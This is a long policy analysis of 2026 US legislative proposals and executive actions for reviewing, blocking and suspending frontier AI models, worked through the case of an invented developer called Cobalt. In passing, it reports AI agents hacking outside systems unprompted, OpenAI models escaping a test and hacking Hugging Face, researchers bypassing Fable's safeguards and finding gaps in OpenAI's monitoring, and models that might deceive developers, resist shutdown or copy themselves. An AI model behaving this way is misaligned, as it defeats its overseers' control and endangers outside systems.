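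Transluce will have privileged access to a handful of models, at least one of which only OpenAI uses, and to their unedited reasoning. It will also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

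Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for voluntarily inviting credible evaluators, but he concludes that the program falls short of Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. His view of Goodfire's part seems right, since a team whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers is helping with safety more than checking it.

The most important restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though outsiders have no other way to examine them. OpenAI may have good security reasons for this, but a government inspector would need to be able to report such results to the supervisor in full, even if the public never saw them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

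## Government review before release and the power to block it

If an inspector finds that a model is dangerous, someone needs the power to keep it off the market. A licensing law gives regulators that power by requiring their approval for every release. Several Senate plans would instead let a developer release its model without approval once officials had had a limited time to examine it. The developer would have to tell the government about the release in advance or hand over the model. Some of the plans would let officials block the release after this review, while others would let them only give advice.

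The most detailed plan is S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which U.S. Senator Mitt Romney, Republican of Utah, introduced in December 2024. Another Republican, two Democrats and an independent cosponsored it. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

### Notice, testing and review under S. 5616

The bill would create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an Under Secretary. Within a year of enactment, the Under Secretary would work with other agencies to design a standard evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers.

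Suppose Cobalt, the invented chatbot company, has finished a model and wants to sell access to it. Cobalt's staff would run the government's evaluation and send the Under Secretary a written notice with the results. The Under Secretary could then choose whether to start a review. In a review, officials would score the results with a standard rubric and decide whether Cobalt had done enough to keep the model from producing dangerous outputs. They would also check whether Cobalt had met the Act's other requirements, such as security standards for model weights, and could ask for any additional materials they considered necessary. They would have 90 days to finish the review and five more to tell Cobalt the result.

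The evaluation would measure how much a model adds to existing dangers. The Under Secretary would set a "baseline risk," meaning how well a person could create one of the five threats without access to a covered frontier model. In a hypothetical exercise, 100 biology students try to write a workable plan for producing a toxin, and 4 succeed with textbooks and a search engine, while 12 succeed with Cobalt's model. The model has tripled the success rate, or raised it by 8 percentage points. The bill doesn't specify how large an increase is too large, so the Under Secretary would have to set that limit in the rubric. Congress would receive the rubric but would not have to approve it.

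The choice of baseline could decide some cases. Suppose a rival's frontier model is already on sale and also helps 12 students in 100. Officials could still prohibit Cobalt's model, because they would compare it with a world without frontier models. This stops developers from defending each new model as no more dangerous than the last one. It could also keep a product off the market without protecting anyone, since a criminal could use the rival's model. The baseline does include models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If a free model below that threshold already helped 12 students in 100, Cobalt's would add nothing to the baseline.

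The Under Secretary could not require the evaluation to cover any other risk. It would not cover a model deceiving its developer or resisting shutdown unless that behavior also created one of the five dangers. This omission is more serious after the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents hacked outside systems without being told to. Testing whether a model can break into a network doesn't show whether it will do so unprompted.

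The developer would also run the tests itself. A standard test can set how many times the developer must run each question and which tools the model may use, which would prevent some selective reporting that an inspector might otherwise have to uncover. But S. 5616 doesn't require officials to repeat any of the developer's experiments, whereas *Certified Safe* would have them repeat a sample. Officials could probably demand access to the model as one of the "additional materials," but they would need the staff to use it.

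### Prohibition, appeal and penalties

The Under Secretary could prohibit a release after finding that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" national security risks of one of the five kinds. Cobalt would have to receive the order and an explanation within five days of the end of the review. Cobalt could improve the model and request another review, which the office would have to complete within 90 days. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

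Under section 9, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Any breach of the Act, including a failure to submit test results, would bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. Cobalt takes in nearly $13 million a day, so it could treat the fine as a cost of doing business, but its executives would take the threat of prison more seriously. The U.S. Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce any requirement.

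However, the bill expressly forbids only the release of a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. Cobalt would have to test its model and give notice before release, but the bill does not require it to wait for a review to finish. It could send the notice on Monday and open the model to customers on Tuesday. A prohibition three months later might get a model removed from Cobalt's servers, but it would not affect weights that others had already downloaded. The Secretary of Commerce might be able to fix this by regulation, since the bill allows rules on the timing of the notice, but it would be safer for Congress to write the wait into the law. For example, the office could have ten days to decide whether to review a model. The developer could not release it until the ten days had passed or, if the office chose to review it, until the review was over.

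If Congress added a waiting period, it would also need to change when the 90 days begin. They run from the day the Under Secretary accepts the notice, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting it. An overworked office could gain time by repeatedly calling the paperwork incomplete.

The bill also does not mention conditional approval. If Cobalt's model were safe for vetted hospitals but not for the public, the Under Secretary could say so when prohibiting the release, and Cobalt could submit a narrower plan. A second review might take another 90 days, which seems wasteful when both sides already agree on the narrower release.

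### The Energy Department's testing program

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would have the government do the testing, through a program that the Department of Energy would set up within 90 days of enactment. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to develop a system would have to take part and hand over materials on request, including code, training data and weights. A developer that didn't comply could not release its system. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, whereas S. 5616 caps it at $1 million a day.

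The department's testers would try at least as hard as real attackers to get past a model's safeguards. They would study a much wider range of dangers than S. 5616 allows, from loss of control to harm to labor markets. Some of the definitions are extremely broad. Loss of control, for example, includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction," so a chatbot that wrote 300 words when a user asked for 200 would qualify. The definition only guides what the testers look for, so its breadth is less of a problem here than in a law on reporting incidents, where it would be unworkable.

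Biometric Update described the bill as forcing developers to submit their models for testing before release, and Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), emphasized that developers would submit information before deployment. The bill would ban release if the developer did not take part, but the model would not have to pass the tests. If the testers found that Cobalt's model could help a novice make a biological weapon, Cobalt could still release it the day after reading their report, provided it had answered every request.

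The department would also have no deadline for finishing its review, after which Cobalt could go ahead without it. A cautious official could delay a release for months by asking for more materials. The bill could therefore do too little to restrain a developer that cooperates but ignores the results, while unduly delaying one that is only waiting for the department to finish.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, similarly argued that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory power, but that requiring developers to provide information under threat of fines amounts to a regulatory scheme and would certainly grow into a more active one. The post also noted that the bill provides no new funding. The department would have to find money elsewhere for testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers, or models would wait longer for testing.

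The program is meant to become more active. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight, based on the tests and updated every year. It would have to cover standards, certification, licensing and continuous monitoring of computing hardware, and could propose a new agency. The program would also prepare options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licenses from the start. Their newer bill would gather evidence first, which is sensible when nobody has agreed on a test of safety. But until Congress acted on the recommendation, officials could not block a dangerous release.

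In September 2026, the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote on the bill. In their letter, which Solender quoted, they cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Having a sponsor from each party helps because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the election, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

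### Senate proposals in the second half of 2026

Senator Mark Warner, Democrat of Virginia, introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, on July 21, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, as PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) records. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before release. A developer that refused would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

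The NSA could not stop the release. The law firm King & Spalding explains in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* that the agency would share guidance on security threats, and the developer could decide whether to follow it. The firm contrasts this compulsory access with the voluntary arrangement of 2026, which gives the government up to 30 days. The guidance would still have some force, because a developer that released a model against the NSA's warning would find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

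Warner's later bill with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey would create an AI Safety Board and require access 45 days before release, more than twice the earlier period. In an interview in Grube's *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (2026), Schatz argued that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected to the bill on September 29.

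Cruz had been negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, Democrat of Minnesota, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported on September 10 that people following the talks considered the bill the only viable option before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to prefer meaningful action to "policy perfection."

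Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) gives the fullest account of the draft, citing Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The bill would apply to the most capable models, whose developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, though companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

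The duty of care could be useful even without the power to block releases. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. If Cobalt said its monitoring was adequate, the secretary could ask for the evidence before anything went wrong. The FRONTIER Act would give officials much less power to follow up, especially with developers below its top tier. But "reasonable" is vague, so a company would have trouble knowing whether its precautions were enough until the secretary or a judge told it.

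The senators also had to decide who would test the models. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes this as the main dispute. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with sophisticated cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) presents her public doubts as an early sign of trouble.

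The national laboratories' one clear advantage is in testing for nuclear weapons risks, because some of the relevant knowledge is secret and a developer's employees without security clearances may not recognize a dangerous answer. Those employees may do better at testing for cyberattack risks, since they know their own models well and much of the relevant expertise is in private companies.

The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement yet, so any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. According to Stan, Cruz had already canceled a vote before the August recess to focus on child safety.

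Cantwell published her own principles in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes them as a comprehensive framework for "catastrophic" risks. On the same day, a House Democrat released draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Cantwell is the committee's top Democrat, so it would probably be hard to win her party's votes for a bill that relied on developers to test themselves.

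The American AI Security Act also dates from September 2026. That month, Representative Ro Khanna, Democrat of California, proposed going further than the Senate negotiators, with certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Certification would bring back the licensing question that the negotiators were trying to avoid.

### One model, ready on March 1

The proposals would delay a release by very different amounts. Suppose Cobalt has finished a model and all its own tests, including any the government requires, by March 1. It submits its notice or the model that day and waits for an answer. Officials accept the submission immediately and then use all the time they have. If a decision goes against Cobalt, it files its next request the day it gets that decision.

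| Proposal and outcome | Release date | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S. 5616, if officials choose not to review the model | March 1 | None |
| Warner's July bill, S. 5061 | March 22 | 21 days |
| Warner–Schatz–Kim bill | April 15 | 45 days |
| S. 5616, if the model passes its review | June 3 | 94 days |
| S. 5616, if the Under Secretary prohibits it and the Secretary reverses the decision | September 1 | 184 days |
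| S. 5616, if the Under Secretary prohibits it and it passes a second review | September 5 | 188 days |
| S. 5616, if it fails both reviews and the Secretary then allows it | December 4 | 278 days |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | No fixed date | March 1 at the earliest |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft | No published timetable | Unknown |

The dates for S. 5616 assume that Cobalt waits to release the model, which the bill doesn't clearly require. Cobalt might instead release it on March 1 and receive a prohibition on June 3, after customers had used it for three months.

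Some of the delay in the other rows could overlap with work that Cobalt would do anyway. If the government accepted a nearly finished model, Cobalt could hand it over on January 15 and complete its own safety tests while officials did theirs. The 45 days would then end by March 1, and the bill would not have delayed Cobalt at all. But if Cobalt changed the model after January 15, officials would have examined a different model from the one the public received. A reasonable compromise would be to start the 45 days early and require Cobalt to report later changes, with a few extra days for large ones. S. 5616 allows less overlap because its review period starts only after Cobalt has submitted its evaluation results.

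A 94-day wait would also use up at least a quarter of a developer's lead over its rivals, if Salvador is right that such a lead never lasts longer than a year. American rivals would face the same wait, which reduces the damage. Foreign developers would face it too under S. 5616, because the bill covers any sufficiently large model that people in the United States can use. The bill would be difficult to enforce against a foreign company that posted its weights online.

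A 278-day delay would harm Cobalt much more, but it would follow two reviews in which officials found serious dangers. The Under Secretary would also have had two chances to explain what needed fixing. The 94-day delay for a model that turns out to be safe is a stronger objection. Because S. 5616 makes the review optional, officials could reduce such delays by reviewing only models that score above a certain level on the standard test and promptly clearing the rest.

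### What officials could learn in the time

A few weeks is long enough to find problems in a model or its safeguards, but not to rule them out. METR and Redwood researchers found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks, the same length as the notice period in Warner's July bill. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, a harder question, would have used most of the 90-day period in S. 5616, and its estimate was still quite uncertain. In both cases, the researchers worked inside the companies, so a government office that received only the weights might learn less in the same time.

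The limits of testing are partly statistical. Suppose officials ask Cobalt's model for help with a weapon 1,000 times, in varied ways, and it refuses every time. If the model helped with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of 1,000 refusals would be (1 − *p*)^1,000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. Officials could therefore be fairly confident that the model helps no more than about 3 times in 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 attempts by customers would produce about 30 dangerous answers.

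Automated tests can make a million attempts in a few days, which would bring the limit down to about 3 in a million. This kind of test is limited less by time than by its assumption that attackers will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. Attackers will look for questions that nobody tried. To test for those, skilled people have to invent attacks and judge whether the answers would really help a criminal, and both jobs take longer than running the model.

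The length of the review constrains studies with human participants more. The office could measure its baseline in advance, but it would need new volunteers to see how much Cobalt's model helps. A written exercise might take a week. Carrying out harmless versions of the laboratory steps might take eight weeks, which would fit within the 90 days of S. 5616 but not within either of Warner's periods. A short review would have to rely on written answers and expert judgment, and novices may write better plans than they could carry out in a laboratory.

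Officials could accomplish much more if their work began before March 1. A supervisor with staff at the company could test earlier versions during training and spend the final weeks on what had changed. It would also need to test the model again after release, since a model can gain abilities later. A review in March can reasonably establish whether skilled testers, using the methods available then, found a serious danger. That is enough to justify blocking some releases, but a model that passes could still prove dangerous by autumn.

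### Whether officials or judges should decide

Under S. 5616, the Under Secretary would decide whether to prohibit a model, and any appeal would go to the Secretary of Commerce, who is the Under Secretary's superior and serves the same president. The bill doesn't mention a right to sue, but the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies, would normally let a developer challenge a final decision in court. The judge would mostly ask whether the office had followed the law and had reasonable grounds, rather than decide afresh whether the model was safe.

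The Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune negotiators wanted to name the courts explicitly, but Rozen reported that they were still discussing how much power the government would have. That power depends heavily on who must go to court. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials want to block the merger, they generally have to persuade a federal judge. By contrast, if the FDA refuses to approve a drug, the company has to show in court that the refusal was unlawful.

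If Congress copied merger law, Cobalt could release its model at the end of the waiting period unless the government had won an injunction. Under the drug rule, the model would stay off the market while Cobalt sued. The same judge could reach different results on the same evidence under the two rules, because the side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be with frontier models.

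Judges are harder to pressure than officials, and a judge would have to hear both sides and give reasons. An administration could use a block to punish a company whose executives had criticized the president, or let a friendly company's model through. This risk is realistic now that the administration has restricted models from two leading developers without a statute written for the purpose. Companies would also be more willing to share bad test results with an office that could not use them to shut down a product on its own authority.

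On the other hand, a judge has no laboratory and may never have handled a case about biological weapons. Some of the evidence would be classified, which would slow the hearing and limit what Cobalt's lawyers could see. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but a full decision may take months. Judges also usually expect evidence that harm is likely, but the best reason to delay a model may be that its developer has not tested it enough for anyone to know whether harm is likely.

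These arguments support letting the Under Secretary stop a release for 30 days after giving written reasons, and requiring a judge's approval to block it for longer. Cobalt could ask the judge to lift the order before the 30 days end. Congress might limit even the 30-day power to models with downloadable weights and to the gravest dangers, since Cobalt can still shut off a model that runs only on its own servers. A mistaken hold would cost the company a month of sales, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

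## Emergency suspension and corrective orders

A hold before release doesn't help if a model turns out to be dangerous once customers are using it. No federal statute written for AI lets an official suspend such a model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to take two off the market.

### What the administration did in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began work on an executive order. President Trump had planned to sign it on May 21 but postponed it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and then dropped the idea.

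Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, directing the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to decide which models count as frontier models and to write a voluntary framework for reviewing them. A developer could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," the selected organizations that receive a model early.

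Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, Anthropic's model for general use. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards to make it find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export license for a particular item. Officials can send such a letter without first writing an industry-wide rule.

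The controls applied only to foreign nationals. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of its customers there too. It had no reliable way to do this in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later in June, and the models were available again by July 1.

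On June 26, OpenAI offered its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. More than two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

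### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, also wrote the fullest version of the critics' case, the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. Without explicit authority from Congress, the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to the secrecy and to the lack of any limit on the president's discretion.

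The administration bases its position on the text of the executive order, which states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On this view, developers take part by choice and OpenAI agreed to a request. The export controls were a separate measure under an existing law and lasted less than three weeks.

Both sides are partly right. Mythos and Fable did need a license for foreign users, but OpenAI needed no permission for GPT-5.6 and could have refused the request, although refusing would have been risky two weeks after Anthropic had lost its two best models. The critics have their strongest case on criteria and appeals. A developer cannot prepare for a test that officials have not published. The export control statute also exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, which leaves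 a company with little beyond constitutional claims and the argument that officials exceeded their powers. But Commerce acted within days of learning of a danger, and a new law would need to preserve that speed.

Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He mentions the FRONTIER Act as an early attempt.

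### The finding under section 8

Section 8 of the July 2026 text of the U.S. House bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to find in writing that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and give the facts and reasons. If the department had published methods for judging such risks, its staff would have to apply them and attach the results. The Secretary would also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, whose office would have most of the expertise, but could overrule the Under Secretary.

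The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or impending, so the harm could be years away. For example, a model sold by Cobalt, the invented chatbot company, might be able to help a criminal who would need two years to build a weapon. The Secretary could arguably act immediately because the risk already exists, but a judge might rely on the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and overturn the order.

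Federal mining law has a clearer test. An inspector can order miners out when a condition could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before the operator can correct it. If Congress borrowed this test, the Secretary could not suspend Cobalt's model if the company could fix its filter within a week, long before the criminal had finished. But the Secretary could stop Cobalt from publishing the weights, because Cobalt could not correct anything once they were published.

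An order could be narrow, applying only to certain customers, uses or channels of access, or only while a specified safeguard was missing. In June, Commerce restricted access by nationality. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so the restriction ended up cutting off all of them. An order that identified the missing safeguard might have let most customers keep their access.

### One order through the calendar

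Every case would begin with a provisional order, which the Secretary could issue on a preliminary determination before making the full finding. The Secretary would normally have to notify the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger was too imminent to wait, the Secretary could issue the order without notice, explaining why in writing and promptly offering the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

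Suppose Cobalt's private evaluator reports to the Secretary that a simple trick makes the model guide novices through producing a nerve agent. The evaluator would have to refer an imminent risk within 72 hours. The Secretary serves a provisional order on April 1 without warning. Until Cobalt blocks the trick, the order cuts off all customers whose identity Cobalt has not verified. Both sides then use all the time they are allowed.

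| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| April 1 | The provisional order takes effect when Cobalt receives it |
| April 4 | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress the order and its basis |
| April 11 | Last day for Cobalt to apply for a hearing, which it does |
| May 11 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| May 15 | The Secretary makes the full finding and issues a final order, a day before the provisional one would lapse |
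| May 18 | Cobalt sues in federal court in Washington |
| May 28 | Last day for the court to set a schedule |
| August 13 | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on a fresh finding |
| November 11 | The first renewal lapses, unless the Secretary makes another fresh finding |

Cobalt could get the order lifted much sooner by fixing the model. If it blocked the trick on April 10 and applied for rescission that day, the Secretary would have to answer by April 24. The order must contain the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once Cobalt has met them. This is an improvement on June, when the department did not say publicly what Anthropic would have to do to satisfy it.

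Applying early for a hearing could also shorten a provisional order, which lapses after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. If Cobalt applied on April 2, the Secretary would have to decide by May 2, and the order would lapse by May 9.

The deadlines could also end restrictions on a dangerous model. If Cobalt had asked for a hearing and the Secretary had not decided by May 16, the provisional order would lapse, and the Secretary could not issue a final one. The Secretary also could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. These limits stop officials from extending a temporary order indefinitely, but a department with few experts might lose a strong case by running out of time. Allowing one short extension, with a judge's approval, would reduce that risk.

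The Secretary could renew the final order any number of times, for up to 90 days at a time. Every renewal would need a new finding based on current facts, and Cobalt could challenge each one in court.

### The hearing and the courts

At the hearing, the government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and let Cobalt see all the information it had relied on. However, the Act doesn't define "adequate," and the Secretary, whose department issued the order, could appoint the hearing officer.

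Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. In the example, Cobalt would have to wait more than six weeks to bring an ordinary legal challenge. If the order shut the model down completely, and the model brought in half of Cobalt's revenue, 45 days would cost the company about $290 million. Section 8 provides no compensation if the Secretary turns out to be wrong.

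Once Cobalt could sue, the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, the usual standard for agency decisions. Appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit, and both courts would have to handle the case quickly.

The long wait for a judge is the weakest part of section 8, and banking law shows that it isn't necessary. Bank regulators can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately, but the bank has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend it. Congress could give AI developers the same right and still let the Secretary act without waiting for a judge.

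In October, Anthropic confirmed that it had drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department would need a court order to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Critics objected that the bill would let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) answers that a threshold for one emergency power doesn't make smaller harms acceptable. He welcomes a test that a court can enforce, but warns that regulated companies tend to propose standards they can meet. Anthropic had not published the full draft, so its definition of "imminent" and its burden of proof, which would matter more than the number of deaths, were unknown.

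Section 8 would require the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions, but not provisional orders, so the public would learn little at first. Four congressional committees would receive every order within three days, which would make them the main outside check during the first six weeks. They would also receive a report on the use of the power twice a year.

The penalties are strong enough for a company of Cobalt's size. Each violation of an order would cost up to $10 million a day, more than three-quarters of what Cobalt takes in. A willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison. The U.S. Attorney General could also get an injunction without the proof of irreparable harm that courts usually require.

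### The exclusive-route clause

According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, section 8 is "the exclusive means" by which any federal actor, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not rely on another law for such a restriction unless that law expressly referred to section 8. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to have it declared so.

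The clause covers only actions that officials take at least in substantial part because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been in force on June 12, and Commerce had sent Anthropic its letter because officials feared an imminent catastrophe, Anthropic could have ignored the letter and gone to court. But Commerce could have given another purpose, such as keeping hacking tools away from foreign adversaries, and a judge would have had to work out the officials' true reason. Officials could avoid section 8 by claiming that the danger was smaller, which would give the government more freedom to act against a moderate danger than against a grave one.

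The clause would also do little about requests. The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 had the effect of restricting the model, so the clause might cover it if officials feared a catastrophe. But making a request unenforceable does not help a company that is afraid to refuse. It would be more useful to require that such requests be published, or at least reported to Congress within three days, as emergency orders are.

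Congress could broaden the clause to cover any restriction based on a model's dangerous abilities. That would close the route Commerce used in June, although it might also block ordinary export controls on models for foreign militaries. An exception for sales abroad would preserve those controls, but it would have to keep officials from cutting off customers in the United States.

### Shutdown orders from Homeland Security

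On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that the Center for American Progress calls the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. In certain emergencies, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported that the bill cites the incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.

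CISA would write rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covered. A developer without a working kill switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum in section 8.

The first requirement fills a gap in the FRONTIER Act, whose drafters seem to assume that a developer can stop its model when the Secretary tells it to. A developer may not be able to stop an agent that has copied itself onto other computers, or a model that a hospital's software depends on. The Act's closest provision requires a large developer's safety framework to cover how the company responds to incidents. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* recommends that companies practice shutting systems down and record how long it takes and what else stops working. A regulator could check such a drill more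 easily than a written promise.

The Lieu–Moran bill could also apply to smaller emergencies. The Hugging Face incident involved a loss of control, which is one of the bill's triggers, but by all accounts it fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under section 8, the Secretary would have needed evidence that the next escape could cause harm on that scale. Homeland Security might have been able to act on the escape itself, depending on CISA's rules. A lower threshold is appropriate for a short, limited order, such as a one-week pause of a particular hacking test, but it would be harder to justify for shutting down a model that millions of people use.

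Congress would need to reconcile the two bills before passing both. If Homeland Security ordered a shutdown because of an imminent catastrophe, the developer could argue that section 8 was the only lawful way to order one. The kill switch bill would need to refer expressly to section 8, and the two departments would need a rule on which acts first. Otherwise a developer might receive conflicting orders during an emergency.

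### The SAFE AI Act outline

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT), and Don Beyer (D-VA) published an outline of another bill on November 19. Their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. It would also provide due process and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger protections. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

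"Serious and immediate danger" could be broader or narrower than the trigger in section 8. A model that was helping someone attack a single hospital might qualify even if fewer than 50 people were at risk, but "immediate" seems to exclude the criminal who needs two years. Bureau of AI objects that the phrase requires judgment but provides no measurement, so officials would have to decide under pressure what evidence is enough. A statute can't list every emergency, but it can require the agency to publish its methods in advance. The FRONTIER Act only encourages this. The Secretary must apply published methods before making a full finding, but section 8 doesn't require the department to publish any.

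### Corrective orders

Most problems a supervisor finds will not justify an emergency order. Suppose an audit shows that 400 Cobalt employees can copy the weights of the company's best model, though only 30 need access. No catastrophe is imminent, so section 8 would not apply. If Cobalt's framework limited access to 30 people, the government could seek a fine or an injunction. If the framework was vague, officials might have to rely on Cobalt to follow its auditor's advice.

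Representative Trahan's November 2026 revisions to the FRONTIER Act would add corrective orders for this kind of case. A corrective order requires a developer to fix a stated deficiency but can leave the model running. Cobalt might have 30 days to remove the extra accounts, without its customers noticing. According to Bureau of AI, the updated bill also includes a new Office of AI Security and civil penalties for near misses.

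Supervisors in other industries rely on such orders. Bank regulators can order a bank to correct an unsafe practice while it stays open. In mining, an inspector who finds a violation sets a deadline for fixing it, and can order miners out of the affected area if the operator misses the deadline without good reason. Linking the two powers lets officials start with a mild measure and gives the company a clear reason to comply. A similar rule for AI could let the supervisor restrict a model when its developer ignored an order to fix a serious weakness, even without proof that a catastrophe was imminent.

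A corrective order works only if the developer knows how to fix the deficiency. An order to "reduce the accounts to 30 by May 1" is easy to carry out and check. An order to stop a model from deceiving its developer is much harder, because researchers cannot reliably remove deception or confirm that it is gone. Cobalt could retrain the model and still be unable to prove that it had complied. Such an order would in practice become a suspension, so it should come with the same hearing and access to a court.

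### After the weights are public

Suspension works best on a model that runs only on its developer's servers, as Anthropic's withdrawal in June showed. If the weights were public, the Secretary could order Cobalt to take the files off its website, but the order would not recall copies that people had already downloaded. If people had downloaded the weights 100,000 times and deleted 99 percent of the copies, 1,000 would remain, and anyone who had one could share it.

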